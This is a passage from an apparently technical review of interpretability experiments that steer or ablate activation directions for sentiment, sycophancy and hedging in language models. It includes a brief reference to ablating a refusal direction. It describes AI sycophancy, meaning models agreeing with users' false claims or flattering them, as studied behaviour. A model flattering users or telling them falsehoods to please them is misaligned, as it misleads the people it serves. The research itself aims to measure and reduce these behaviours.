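Names can store sentiment too. Tigges and colleagues gave Pythia 2.8B stories like one in which John hates parties, Mary loves them, and both are invited to a gala. The story ends with "John feels very", and the model has to choose between "excited" and "nervous". Some attention heads copy John's attitude from the comma after "John hates parties" to the second "John" and to "feels", and later heads read it from those two words.

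The researchers measured how much the commas matter by replacing activations with those from a story with the opposite attitudes. They held the attention patterns fixed so that the model could not compensate by attending to other tokens. Replacing the whole phrase, including the comma, reduced the gap between the two answers' scores by 75%. Replacing only the words before the comma reduced it by 38%, and replacing only the comma, which stores a summary of those words, reduced it by about as much (37%).

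This reliance increases with distance. In a version with full stops instead of commas, replacing the full stop had 0.29 times the effect of replacing the phrase when the next sentence followed directly, and 1.15 times the effect when 22 tokens of irrelevant text came in between.

Ablating only at the emotional words would therefore leave copies of the sentiment at punctuation and names. Ablating at all tokens removes these copies too if they lie along the sentiment direction, as they seem to in the film reviews. Ablating that one direction at commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, almost as much as the 19 points lost by replacing each comma's entire activation with the average comma activation.

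### From template reviews to real ones

Tigges and colleagues found their directions using templates, and the directions worked less well on real reviews. To test this in Pythia 1.4B, they replaced the component along a direction with its value from a review of the opposite sentiment, at the layer where this worked best. The table shows how far the model's answer moved, where 100% means all the way to the answer for the opposite review. The last column gives the share of real reviews where the answer flipped.

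| Direction or subspace | Template reviews | Real reviews | Real reviews flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 73.9% | 27.5% | 17.4% |
| Probe | 71.1% | 30.8% | 16.8% |
| DAS, one dimension | 109.8% | 47.0% | 53.5% |
| DAS, two dimensions | 110.4% | 42.8% | 49.0% |
| DAS, three dimensions | 110.2% | 35.9% | 39.4% |
| Random direction | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

The best single direction more than reverses the answer on templates but moves it only about halfway on real reviews. Adding a second or third dimension makes the result on real reviews slightly worse. The larger subspaces came from the same templates, so they can capture only what the templates contain, and the extra dimensions seem to have captured peculiarities of those templates. A subspace fitted to real reviews might well do better, so these results don't show that sentiment has only one dimension.

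Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that they may have found only the strongest component shared by several task-specific directions, rather than a universal sentiment direction. The difference-in-means direction, which was enough to remove refusal, did much worse here than the one found by DAS. They did not report ablating the difference-in-means direction on real reviews, so it is unclear how much sentiment recognition this standard method would remove.

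### Nine emotions and three larger models

In *Nine Emotion Centroids*, Radwan (2026) tested ablation on more recent models, using a direction found without positive or negative labels. Radwan takes about 50 short passages for each of eight emotions, such as joy, tenderness, anger and disgust, plus about 50 neutral passages, and averages the activations for each category to get nine points. The direction along which these points are most spread out tracks how pleasant or unpleasant a text is, and Radwan uses this as the sentiment direction. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a positive sentence scores higher on it than a negative one 77% of the time, compared with 83% for a probe trained on 6,920 labelled sentences.

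Radwan ablated the axis at every layer and token and measured accuracy on 872 sentences from film reviews. The fourth column of the table gives each loss as a share of above-chance accuracy, with chance taken as 50%.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Above-chance accuracy lost | Average loss with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 87.96% | 82.45% | 15% | 0.15 points |
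| Qwen3-1.7B | 84.40% | 68.58% | 46% | 0.88 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.61% | 50.46% | 99% | 0.08 points |

The apparent complete removal of sentiment recognition in the last row may be a result of how accuracy was measured. Radwan trained a probe on each unaltered model's activations, then measured the probe's accuracy on the activations after ablation, rather than the accuracy of the model's own answers. Jiang's experiments showed that an old probe can fail even when a new one can still recover all the information. If ablation shifts every activation by a similar amount, the old probe may put nearly all the sentences in one class and score about 50%. Retraining the probe, or asking the model to classify the sentences, would have distinguished this from a real loss of recognition.

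In Qwen3-8B, Radwan found that the axis detected sentiment best at block (layer) 31, but the ablation used the axis from block 23. The largest loss may therefore come from deleting a relatively poor sentiment direction, which is another reason to suspect that something else made the probe fail.

The random control used only three directions per model. Radwan reports that the loss in Qwen3-8B was 196 standard deviations larger than the random effect, but three draws can't give a reliable standard deviation. A loss of 37 points is clearly not due to chance, but it is still unclear whether it has to do with sentiment, because ablating a random direction usually removes far less of an activation than ablating an axis fitted to the data.

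Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, measured accuracy from the models' own answers and found smaller losses. They identified directions for eight emotions in Qwen2.5 0.5B and 3B. These directions span seven dimensions, and the researchers removed all seven at one middle layer. On tweets, accuracy fell from about 87% to 78% in both models, a loss of roughly a quarter of the above-chance accuracy. On film reviews, it fell from 89.5% to 88.0% in the smaller model and from 91.0% to 86.8% in the larger one, losses of 4% and 10% of the above-chance accuracy.

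Measured by squared length, removing the emotion dimensions changed the activations about 6 times as much as removing seven random dimensions in the smaller model, and 23 times as much in the larger one. Khan and colleagues therefore repeated the test, scaling down the emotion removal until the changes matched. It then lowered scores on tweets by 2.4 and 1.1 points more than random removal did. On film reviews the difference was under 0.7 points and not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. This control is severe because the squared length of the change grows with the square of the fraction removed, so matching it meant removing only about two-fifths of the emotion component in the smaller model and one-fifth in the larger.

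Even fully removing the seven dimensions was a limited test of whether a model's recognition of sentiment can be removed. They contained only 41% to 59% of the squared length of the difference in means between positive and negative texts, and later layers could rebuild the deleted information. These experimental choices may explain the contrast with the 76% loss in Pythia as much as any difference between the models does.

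### Why Qwen loses accuracy but can't be steered

Radwan also steered eight models by adding multiples of the axis as they generated text. In the Llama and Mistral models, larger multiples tended to produce more positive text, with rank correlations between 0.32 and 0.45. In the Qwen and Gemma models, the correlation was near zero. Qwen3-8B seems to depend on the axis more than any other model when it is ablated, but adding the axis did not make its text more positive. Radwan attributes the difference in steering to how each family was pretrained.

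The results need not conflict, because the ablation test used a probe to check whether sentiment could be read from the activations, while the steering test evaluated the text the model wrote. A direction could encode what the model has understood about a review without affecting the tone of the model's own writing.

The axis may also be a poor sentiment direction in Qwen. Khan and colleagues found that in the Qwen2.5 models, a single direction accounted for over 99% of the variance of activations on neutral text at the layers they used. A direction that dominant can easily contaminate an emotion axis. Their own axis, the average of four positive emotions minus the average of four negative ones, had a cosine similarity of only 0.04 to 0.23 with the difference in means between positive and negative texts. Projecting the dominant direction out of the axis raised the similarity to between 0.55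 and 0.72.

The correction made steering much more effective. The raw axis moved the models' preference for "positive" over "negative" less than the strongest of 50 random directions did. The corrected axis moved it more than all 50 did, on both datasets and at every strength tested. So with a better direction, steering can change the sentiment judgements of at least some Qwen models.

This contamination would explain both of Radwan's results. Adding a small multiple of the axis would push the model's activations mostly along a direction unrelated to sentiment. Deleting the axis would remove a large component from every activation and could easily disrupt the probe. A comparison with random directions would not reveal the problem, since they rarely overlap much with the dominant direction.

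This is a conjecture, because Khan and colleagues used older, smaller models and built their axis differently. The axis in Qwen3-8B also detected sentiment at block 31 about as well as the one in Llama, which suggests that contamination at that block was mild. But the ablation used block 23, and Radwan reports that the axis detects sentiment much worse in the middle of the network. A badly chosen axis therefore seems a more likely explanation than a model that depends on sentiment in one direction and ignores it in the other.

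### Removing tone from generated text

Steering can change the tone of what a model writes. Tigges and colleagues had GPT-2 small continue an enthusiastic review while they added increasingly negative multiples of the sentiment direction. The continuations gradually turned hostile without losing much coherence. The experiment used a single prompt, and it doesn't show that the model needs the direction to express sentiment.

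No published experiment seems to have deleted a sentiment direction throughout a model and then rated how positive or negative its open-ended writing was. The closest is by Dang and Ngo, who tested specific emotions and ablated directions only at the final layer. They asked three models for stories whose main character was happy, sad, angry or afraid, and deleted the direction for that emotion. Words associated with the emotion appeared 17% less often on average, but the share of stories in which another model detected the emotion fell by only 2.9 percentage points.

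The stories about anger suggest why. In those stories, the direction mostly promoted closing quotation marks after exclamations and questions, because the characters expressed their anger by shouting. Deleting the direction removed the shouted dialogue, but the models described the anger in the narration instead, and the judge found anger about as often as before.

For the other three emotions, Dang and Ngo also subtracted three times the component, using a corrected version of the direction. This reverses the component and doubles its size instead of just deleting it. Emotion words fell by 60% and detected emotion by 19 points, but the intervention also changed more than half of the models' answers to unrelated prompts.

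These results are some evidence that tone is harder to remove than refusal, because a story can convey sadness through its events as well as its vocabulary. But the test was not very strong. It deleted the direction only at the final layer, which affects the choice of the next word but not the computation in earlier layers. Deleting it at every layer might have a larger effect. The prompts also instructed the model to express the emotion, which worked against the ablation.

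*The Pain Axis* (2026) tested narrower concepts than sentiment. The researchers removed directions for pain, fear and negative emotion throughout 25 models, both by editing the weights and during inference. In 24 of them, replies to distressing scenarios stayed essentially the same. The researchers warn against reading much into this, because the unmodified models had shown no distress and had mostly agreed with the user or explained that an AI has no human feelings. The experiment therefore could not show whether removing the directions would change the tone of a model that did write negatively.

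## Can sycophancy be removed?

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It seems a good candidate for removal by ablation because, like refusal, it is a response to the user, and many chat models show it without being prompted to. But the term covers several behaviours, including accepting a false claim, praising a bad essay, and abandoning a correct answer because the user asks "Are you sure?"

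Steering can make models more or less sycophantic, and it can change false agreement without much effect on correct agreement or praise. It is much less clear whether ablation can remove any of these behaviours. The experiments below steer models, swap activations between runs, or switch off attention heads and groups of features. None deletes a sycophancy direction throughout a model and then examines what the model writes. In the closest comparison with refusal, one direction accounted for about 30% of the measured sycophancy and almost all of the measured refusal, though the two tests were not equally demanding.

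### Agreement and praise

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) compares three behaviours. Suppose a user believes that 18 − 12 = 5 and asks the model for the answer. Replying "5" is *sycophantic agreement* if the model can work out that the answer is 6. If the user had said 6, replying "6" would be *genuine agreement*. *Sycophantic praise* is exaggerated praise of the user, whether or not the user is right. In the first case, the reply "You are brilliant. I think 18 − 12 = 5" would be both sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise.

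A model could also answer wrongly because it doesn't know the answer, so the researchers kept only questions that it answered correctly when the user expressed no view. They used genuine agreement as a control, because a model that stopped accepting false claims by contradicting everyone would not be an improvement.

The questions came from nine datasets, one of simple arithmetic and eight of basic facts, such as translations and which country a city is in. The researchers independently varied whether the user was right and whether the reply contained praise. They also varied the wording of the praise and included phrases like "perfectly adequate", which looks like praise but isn't, so that the praise direction would not just track particular words.

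### How the three directions are related

Vennemeyer and colleagues computed a difference-in-means direction for each behaviour at every layer. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost the same, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. The activations there indicated whether the model was agreeing with the user, but not whether the user it agreed with was right. The two directions began to separate around layer 10 and were nearly perpendicular by layer 25, with a similarity of 0.07. They moved somewhat closer again from layer 30 onwards. The praise direction had a similarity below 0.2 with both at every layer. Four other models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

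The separation in the middle layers is a little surprising, because the model repeats the user's answer in both kinds of agreement, and the text can be identical. If sycophancy were just an overactive tendency to agree, one would expect a single agreement direction throughout the network.

However, the direction for sycophantic agreement may partly reflect falsehood rather than deference to the user, because a sycophantic agreement is also a false statement by a model that can give the correct answer. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how the direction relates to honesty and deception. The section on truthfulness discusses a truth direction specific to sycophancy.

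### Steering one behaviour at a time

Directions at right angles could still affect the same behaviour, so the researchers added multiples of each direction at one layer at a time and counted how often each behaviour occurred on new questions. The table gives the change in percentage points, averaged over all layers.

| Model | Direction | Change in the intended behaviour | Largest change in another behaviour |
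|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.63 | 1.02 |
| Qwen3-30B | Genuine agreement | 8.67 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic praise | 9.34 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-4B | Sycophantic agreement | 10.40 | 1.51 |
| Qwen3-4B | Genuine agreement | 4.13 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-4B | Sycophantic praise | 3.86 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.09 | 0.55 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Genuine agreement | 7.55 | 2.20 |
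| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophantic praise | 38.75 | 7.89 |

These averages include layers where steering did almost nothing, so the effect at the best layers was larger. The steering was also quite selective. The largest side effect, from the praise direction in Llama-3.1-8B, was only about a fifth of the intended change.

This is good evidence that the behaviours are separate, but not that any kind of sycophancy can be removed. The researchers had kept only questions the models answered correctly, so the unsteered rate of sycophantic agreement was close to 0% and there was almost nothing to remove. Steering increased both sycophantic agreement and praise. The only behaviour they steered downwards was genuine agreement, which is desirable and started near its maximum of 50% because the user was right in half of the questions.

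Vennemeyer and colleagues then steered Qwen3-30B on two harder benchmarks. One, SycophancyEval, includes questions about popular misconceptions, such as whether there is a secret military base under Denver Airport. On these questions, the unsteered model agreed with false claims in 49.8% of its outputs. Steering along the sycophantic direction changed this rate 4.5 times as much as it changed any other behaviour. But this ratio measures how selective the steering was, not how much the rate changed.

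In the other benchmark, SYCON-Bench, a user presses a false belief over several turns. Adding the sycophantic direction made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier on average, compared with 0.02 turns for the genuine direction. Like the other steering results, this doesn't show whether the model's sycophancy depends on the direction.

### What deleting the directions tested

In the same study, the researchers also combined a behaviour's directions from all the datasets into a subspace at each layer and projected that subspace out of the activations. They then checked whether they could still detect each behaviour from the dot product of the activation with that behaviour's direction. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a random example with the behaviour scores higher than a random example without it, so 0.5 is chance.

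When they deleted the subspace for sycophantic agreement, the AUROC for sycophantic agreement fell to between 0.44 and 0.55. This had to happen. Let U be a matrix whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the deleted subspace, and let w be a direction inside it, so that UUᵀw = w. The score after deletion is

(h − UUᵀh)·w = h·w − h·(UUᵀw) = h·w − h·w = 0

Every text gets a score of zero, apart from rounding error, so the score can't be used to tell texts apart. The result would be the same if the model had never used the direction. A newly trained probe might still have detected sycophantic agreement, as in Jiang's experiments, and the model might still have agreed with false claims.

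The *other* behaviours remained detectable, which is more informative because the algebra doesn't guarantee it. Deleting the praise subspace didn't affect how well either kind of agreement could be detected. Deleting the subspace for genuine agreement made sycophantic agreement harder to detect in the early layers, where the two directions nearly coincide, but not in the later ones. Steering a behaviour also remained selective after the researchers had removed the subspaces of the other two, so the directions' effects don't come from a component they share.

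If agreement and praise are separate, ablating a direction for "sycophancy" in general may work badly even where steering works well. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation measures sycophantic agreement and the second measures praise. If the sycophantic examples contain equal amounts of both, the difference in means might be (2, 2), which gives the direction r = (1, 1)/√2. Now take a reply that agrees with a false claim but contains no praise, with the activation (2, 0). Subtracting the full difference gives (0, −2), so steering removes the agreement completely and pushes praise below zero. Ablation gives

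h′ = (2, 0) − √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (1, −1)

Half of the agreement remains, so there could still be several kinds of sycophancy even though earlier studies successfully steered it with a single vector. Vennemeyer and colleagues make this point about steering, citing Belrose's proof that a difference in means overlaps with every possible linear encoding of a concept. The overlap is enough for steering to have an effect, but one ablation would remove both kinds completely only if they always occurred in the same proportion.

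### Refusal and sycophancy in the same model

*From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu, 2026) provides the most direct comparison between sycophancy and refusal, because it studies both in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It examines whether steering along a direction works through the same computation that normally produces the behaviour.

To find out, they divided the model into components and the edges that carry one component's output to another. They looked for a small set of edges that could rebuild the part of the activation that lies along a direction, and for another set that could carry the effect of steering to the output. They counted a set as faithful if it recovered at least 85% of the difference between a normal run and an altered one. For sycophancy they used two directions, one from activations at the end of the prompt and one from activations averaged over the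 response. The second follows the persona vectors method described in the section on persona traits.

| | Refusal | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Edges needed to rebuild the component | 699 (0.27% of candidates) | 16,451 (6.3%) for the prompt direction; 14,656 (3.1%) were not enough for the response direction |
| Edges that carry the effect of steering | 8,000 (4.1%) | 2,998 (4.3%) |
| Share of the tested effect carried by one component | 94.2% | 29.73% |

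Steering works through a small set of edges for both sycophancy and refusal, but much more of the network seems to contribute to the sycophancy components than to the refusal component. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu caution that edge counts from different set-ups are not directly comparable.

The 94.2% for refusal comes from an experiment that disabled 3,000 edges that help build the refusal component and measured the log-odds of refusing at the end of the prompt. This value fell from 4.943 to −9.734, while disabling random sets of edges left it between 4.55 and 4.70. Restoring only the component along the refusal direction at one layer, which is one number per token of the prompt, then raised the value to 4.099, recovering 94.2% of the drop.

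For sycophancy, they gave the model pairs of instructions, one to answer sycophantically and one to do the opposite. For each question, they measured the model's preference for a sycophantic answer over a normal one as the sycophantic answer's average log-probability per token minus the normal answer's. This preference was 0.251 under the sycophantic instruction and −0.146 under the opposite one. They then replaced parts of the activation in the sycophantic run with the same parts from the opposite run, at layer 20 and at every token of the response. The last column of the table is calculated from their figures.

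| Part of the activation replaced | Share of the difference removed | Remaining preference for the sycophantic answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.251 |
| Component along the response direction | 29.73% | 0.133 |
| Everything except that component | 48.51% | 0.058 |
| The whole activation | 80.80% | −0.070 |

29.73% is a lot for one dimension out of thousands, so the direction clearly matters. But the model still preferred the sycophantic answer on average after this replacement, and replacing the rest of the activation had a larger effect. Only replacing the whole activation reversed the preference, and even that left a fifth of the difference, perhaps because later layers could still get information about the original instruction from the prompt's activations, which the researchers had not changed.

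This replacement sets the component to the value it has when the model is not being sycophantic, whereas directional ablation sets it to zero. That makes it a reasonable test of removal in one respect, because it does not assume that zero is neutral. However, it is weaker in that it acts at only one layer, and replacing the component at every layer might have a larger effect.

The contrast between 94.2% and 29.73% probably exaggerates how different refusal and sycophancy are. In the refusal test, the researchers selected edges for their ability to rebuild the refusal component, and disabled them by substituting activations from a run with that direction deleted. This mostly removed that one component, so it isn't very surprising that restoring it repaired the damage. The sycophancy test started from two different instructions, which can change the activations in many ways. A matched test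 would take a run on a harmful request and replace its refusal component with the value from a similar harmless request. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu did not run this test, and they present the refusal result as recovery from a particular intervention rather than an account of how refusal normally arises.

The other sycophancy results support the same conclusion, though. GPT-4.1-mini scored the model's free replies to 300 new questions for sycophancy. Shifting activations along the prompt direction closed 54.5% of the gap in scores between the two instructions, shifting them along the response direction closed 21.0%, and doing both closed 74.9%. Each shift moved the component by twice the usual difference between the two instructions, well past its non-sycophantic value, but even with both shifts a quarter of the gap remained.

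The combined effect of the two shifts is almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, as expected if they acted on different parts of the process. But the shifts also differed in layer and in the tokens they affected, so the researchers do not conclude that there are two separate mechanisms.

Broader interventions did remove nearly all of the induced sycophancy. In a test on 32 questions, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu identified 9,776 edges that respond to the difference between the instructions. When they gave these edges their values from the non-sycophantic run, the score fell from 81.95 to 20.35. A set of about 100,000 edges lowered it from 80.53 to 20.46 on 64 questions, slightly below the 22.84 that the non-sycophantic instruction itself produced. They did not compare these results with those from random sets of edges of the same size. Removing the sycophancy this way takes far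 more than one direction. They suggest that sycophancy may have several dimensions, but they can't tell from their experiments how many.

In all of these tests, the models were instructed to be sycophantic, so part of what ablation removed may have been compliance with that instruction. Sycophancy in a model that flatters users without being told to might depend either more or less on a single direction.

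### How a multiple-choice test can mislead

Many studies of sycophancy use multiple-choice questions because these are easy to score. In a typical question, a user gives a self-description, states an opinion and asks whether the model agrees, and the model chooses between "(A) Agree" and "(B) Disagree". Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, found that steering can change the answers to such questions without changing sycophancy.

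They computed a sycophancy direction from 450 of these items. The sycophantic answer was A in exactly half of them, so the average should not have contained a preference for either letter. They then steered three models on 300 new items, balanced the same way. In SmolLM3 3B, the average probability of the sycophantic answer was 0.83 before steering. Subtracting the direction lowered it to 0.57, but adding the direction also lowered it, to 0.65, so the drop after subtraction may not mean that sycophancy was partly removed.

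The reason is that steering had pushed the model towards one option on every item, whatever the user believed. Adding the direction raised the log-odds of A over B by 3.5, which multiplies the odds by more than 30. Suppose the model starts with a probability of 0.83 for the sycophantic answer on every item, or log-odds of about 1.6. Where the sycophantic answer is A, the log-odds rise to 5.1 and the probability to 0.99. Where it is B, they fall to −1.9 and the probability to 0.13. The average is 0.56, well below 0.83, even though the model is as responsive to the user's opinion as before. A push of the same size towards B gives the same average.

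Adding the direction pushed the model mostly towards the word "Agree" rather than the letter A. Two-thirds of the items had "Agree" as option A. When Yang and colleagues swapped the options, the push changed from 3.5 towards A to 1.4 towards B. If the push towards the letter (L) and the push towards the word (G) add, then L + G = 3.5 and L − G = −1.4, so L is about 1.1 and G about 2.5. A sycophantic model should answer "Disagree" when the user disagrees with a statement, but the steered model still tended to answer "Agree".

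Steering only the tokens of the model's own answer removed the push and nearly all of the effect. The probability of the sycophantic answer was 0.82 with the direction subtracted and 0.84 with it added. The artefact varied in strength. In Tülu 3 8B, subtracting the direction caused no net push towards either letter in the original order, but still lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer from 0.79 to 0.59.

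Ablation could produce the same artefact. If a direction contains a general preference for "Agree", deleting it could change how likely the model is to choose each option and look like a change in sycophancy. Swapping the options or testing the model's free replies would reveal this.

Yang and colleagues did test free-form replies, using 20 prompts in which users seek approval for a bad idea or confirmation of a false belief, such as the idea that blood is blue inside the body. GPT-4.1-mini rated the replies for sycophancy from 0 to 100. All the interventions in the table were at layer 15, and the random directions were the same size as the sycophancy direction.

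| Model | Unsteered | Direction subtracted | Direction added | Random directions added (average of three) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 23.0 | 16.8 | 49.5 | 27.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 27.2 | 20.0 | 34.5 | 23.7 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 21.5 | 13.8 | 48.5 | 22.5 |

Adding the direction roughly doubled sycophancy in two of the models, far more than random directions did, and the replies remained coherent. The evidence that subtracting it reduces sycophancy is weaker. Scores fell by only 6 to 8 points, partly because they were low to begin with. In SmolLM3, the fall of 6.2 points had a standard error of 4.2, so it could easily be chance. In OLMo 3, one of the three random directions lowered the score by 6.2 points, almost as much as subtracting the sycophancy direction did.

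### Removing the user's opinion

Another approach is to stop the user's opinion from reaching the answer. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, looked for the attention heads that carry it. They used four-option science questions that a model answered correctly on its own but got wrong when the user said something like "I believe the answer is (B)".

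In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the opinion begins to affect the activation at the last token of the prompt around layer 12, but the model settles on an answer only from layer 17 onwards. The researchers used this gap to distinguish the heads that carry the opinion from the later ones that retrieve an answer. They selected questions on which the model gave in, so the share of sycophantic answers started at 100%. Replacing the outputs of four early heads, out of 1,024, with their outputs from a run without the opinion lowered the share to 13.5%. The opinion was spread more widely in the other two models, where replacing the outputs of ten heads lowered the share to 18.6% in Mistral 7B and 23.0% in Gemma 2 9B.

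The researchers also set heads' outputs to zero, which is closer to ablation because it needs no second run. Zeroing a single head raised accuracy on the misleading prompts by up to 44 percentage points in Llama, 16 in Mistral and 18 in Gemma. In Llama, no single head reduced accuracy on the plain questions by more than 6 points when zeroed. Chen and colleagues report that zeroing a small set of heads removes most of the sycophantic agreement and has little effect on accuracy on the plain questions.

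Of all these experiments, this one comes closest to removing sycophancy. The model was already sycophantic without being instructed to be, and most of the sycophancy disappeared with modest side effects. But the test examined only the choice of a letter immediately after "I believe the answer is (". The plain questions also contained no opinion, so they don't test what happens when the user is right. A model that can no longer take in the user's opinion might also lose genuine agreement and ignore useful corrections.

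Removing a head is also a larger intervention than removing a direction, since one head in Llama can write to 128 dimensions of the residual stream. The extra dimensions may well matter here. Chen and colleagues found evidence that the heads carry a kind of pointer to the option the user prefers. Moving an opinion head's output into a run on an unrelated question raised the probability of the original wrong answer only about a fifth as much as moving an answer-retrieval head's output did. The opinion head's output therefore carries little information about the answer by itself, and the later layers have to retrieve the answer from the prompt.

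With four options, such a pointer has four possible values. By the theorem behind LEACE, hiding it from a linear probe requires making the average activations for all four values equal, which can require removing up to three directions. Ablating only one might therefore leave the model able to tell which option the user wanted. Another direction might control whether the model follows the pointer, and ablating that one could be enough, but Chen and colleagues did not look for such a direction.

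Eight of the ten most important heads stayed the same when the user expressed an opinion by describing the answer without naming it, for example as "the lightest and most abundant element" instead of hydrogen. The overlap was also eight out of ten when the user corrected the model in a second turn, and when the questions had no lettered options.

The figure was only four out of ten when the user expressed doubt without proposing another answer, as in "Are you sure?" Here, a different group of heads seems to suppress the model's original answer, so removing the opinion heads would probably leave much of this sycophancy in place.

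Post-training seems to strengthen the opinion heads rather than create them. Seven of the ten most important heads in Llama's chat model were already among the top ten in the base model, which had no chat training, but the chat model's top ten had less than half as much effect in the base model. Arditi and colleagues similarly found the refusal direction in models before chat fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues' benchmarks also fit this pattern. On three tests of sycophancy, models trained only to follow instructions already scored at least 92% as high as they did after the next stage, training on human preferences.

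### Removing features that grow with sycophancy

In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) replaced the single direction with a group of narrower ones. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that approximates each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Their dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B has 65,536 directions, called features, and about 91 are active at a time.

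A model wrote a neutral reply to each prompt, then rewrote it in three increasingly sycophantic versions and three decreasingly sycophantic ones, giving seven levels. The features selected as relevant were those whose average activation never decreased from one level to the next. This should exclude features that appear in some sycophantic replies for unrelated reasons. A separate model's sycophancy ratings rose steadily across the levels, while measures of style, such as politeness and hedging, changed much less.

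Bohacek and colleagues reduced sycophancy in two ways. One adds a negative amount to the selected features, which is a form of steering. The other, called clamping, sets them to zero. If feature j has activation fⱼ and direction dⱼ, clamping a set C of features gives

h′ = h − Σ fⱼ dⱼ, summed over the features j in C

Clamping removes only the part of the component along dⱼ that the autoencoder attributes to the feature, whereas directional ablation removes the whole component. For example, if dⱼ has length 1, the component along it is 2 and fⱼ is 1.5, clamping leaves 0.5. If the feature is inactive, clamping changes nothing, so it should do less damage to texts without the behaviour, but it may leave some of the behaviour's signal in place. In these experiments, clamping also acted at only one layer.

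Bohacek and colleagues report that their method reduced sycophancy more than comparable methods, including persona vectors and instructing the model not to be sycophantic. Even the replies meant to be neutral tended to be sycophantic, so there was sycophancy to remove without prompting for it. But the method acts on many features at once, so its success doesn't show that ablating any one direction would be enough.

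Some of the selected features also seem to have little to do with ordinary sycophancy. Their automatic labels include "formal honorific salutations across multiple languages" and grandiose claims of authority in role-play. The researchers found that such labels are sometimes inaccurate. If these are accurate, repeated rewriting may have produced exaggerated flattery, and removing its features might not stop a model from politely agreeing that 18 − 12 = 5.

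## Can hedging be removed?

Hedging is the use of words such as "probably", "I think" or "might" to signal that a claim could be wrong. It is easy to confuse with the model's actual uncertainty, which shows in how much its answers vary when a researcher repeats a question many times, or with declining to answer, as in "I don't know". A model can guess in a confident tone, hedge an answer that it gives every time, or decline a question it could have got right. Removing whatever produces the hedging words might therefore hide the model's uncertainty without reducing it.

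Steering can increase or decrease hedging in several models. No published experiment seems to have tested whether ablating a single direction removes hedging from what a model writes. The closest experiment switched off 20 features at once, in one model and on one kind of puzzle.

### How words, uncertainty and declining come apart

A common measure of actual uncertainty is semantic entropy. A researcher samples several answers to a question, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes

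H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. If ten answers all agree, H is 0. If all ten differ, H is ln 10, or about 2.30. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, asked Llama 3.1 8B which famous piece the opera *The Tsar Sultan* contains. It gave ten different responses, only one of which named the "Flight of the Bumblebee".

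Entropy fails to measure uncertainty when a model consistently declines to answer. When asked which TV creatures ate blue string pudding, the same model replied ten times that it didn't know, so its entropy was 0, which would normally indicate certainty.

Declining to answer is not a reliable sign of uncertainty either. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports that on one set of problems, adding an "Unknown" option lowered DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy from 78.4% to 53.0%. The model chose "Unknown" 42.4% of the time, although the problems were no harder.

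Some models' activations also contain better information about their accuracy than their stated probabilities do. When the forecasting model in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) stated a probability of 93%, it was right only 70% of the time. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.044 for a probe on its activations, compared with 0.093 for its stated probabilities.

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that in Qwen2.5 7B, the probe directions for stated confidence and actual accuracy are almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04. Ablating a unit direction r from an activation h changes the component along another unit direction s by −(r·h)(r·s), so deleting the confidence direction would shift the accuracy component by less than 4% of the amount deleted. The model could therefore lose the ability to state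 its confidence while still representing how likely it is to be right.

### A direction for expressed uncertainty

Ji and colleagues looked for a direction that controls how much doubt a model expresses. They asked three chat models short factual questions, telling them to hedge if they were unsure. A larger model scored each answer for expressed uncertainty from 0 to 1. The direction at each layer was the difference between the mean activations for questions with high-scoring answers and those with low-scoring answers, taken at the last token of the question, before the model began its answer. Directions from three sets of questions were similar in the middle and later layers.

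The uncertainty score mixes hedging with declining to answer. In the examples given to the judge, an answer that begins "I'm not really sure about this, but I think" scores only 0.4, while "I don't know" scores 1. For their main experiments, Ji and colleagues put questions with scores of at least 0.9 in the uncertain group, so it probably consisted mostly of questions that the models declined to answer. The direction may therefore represent being unable to answer more than hedging.

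One of their examples fits this reading. Llama 3.1 8B correctly named the Harlem as the third river around Manhattan. With a small multiple of the direction added, it said it was uncertain but still named the Harlem. With a multiple ten times as large, it said it could not verify the name.

The researchers then used the direction to reduce confident errors. They added it only when a model's semantic entropy was high relative to the doubt it expressed, and made its strength proportional to the gap. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

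| | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of expressed uncertainty with semantic entropy, unsteered | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| Confident wrong answers, unsteered | 23.3% | 40.2% | 33.7% |
| Confident wrong answers, random vectors added | 20.1% | 35.2% | 28.8% |
| Confident wrong answers, direction added | 19.0% | 26.2% | 21.6% |
| Questions declined, unsteered | 5.4% | 9.1% | 42.8% |
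| Questions declined, direction added | 8.2% | 19.6% | 55.8% |

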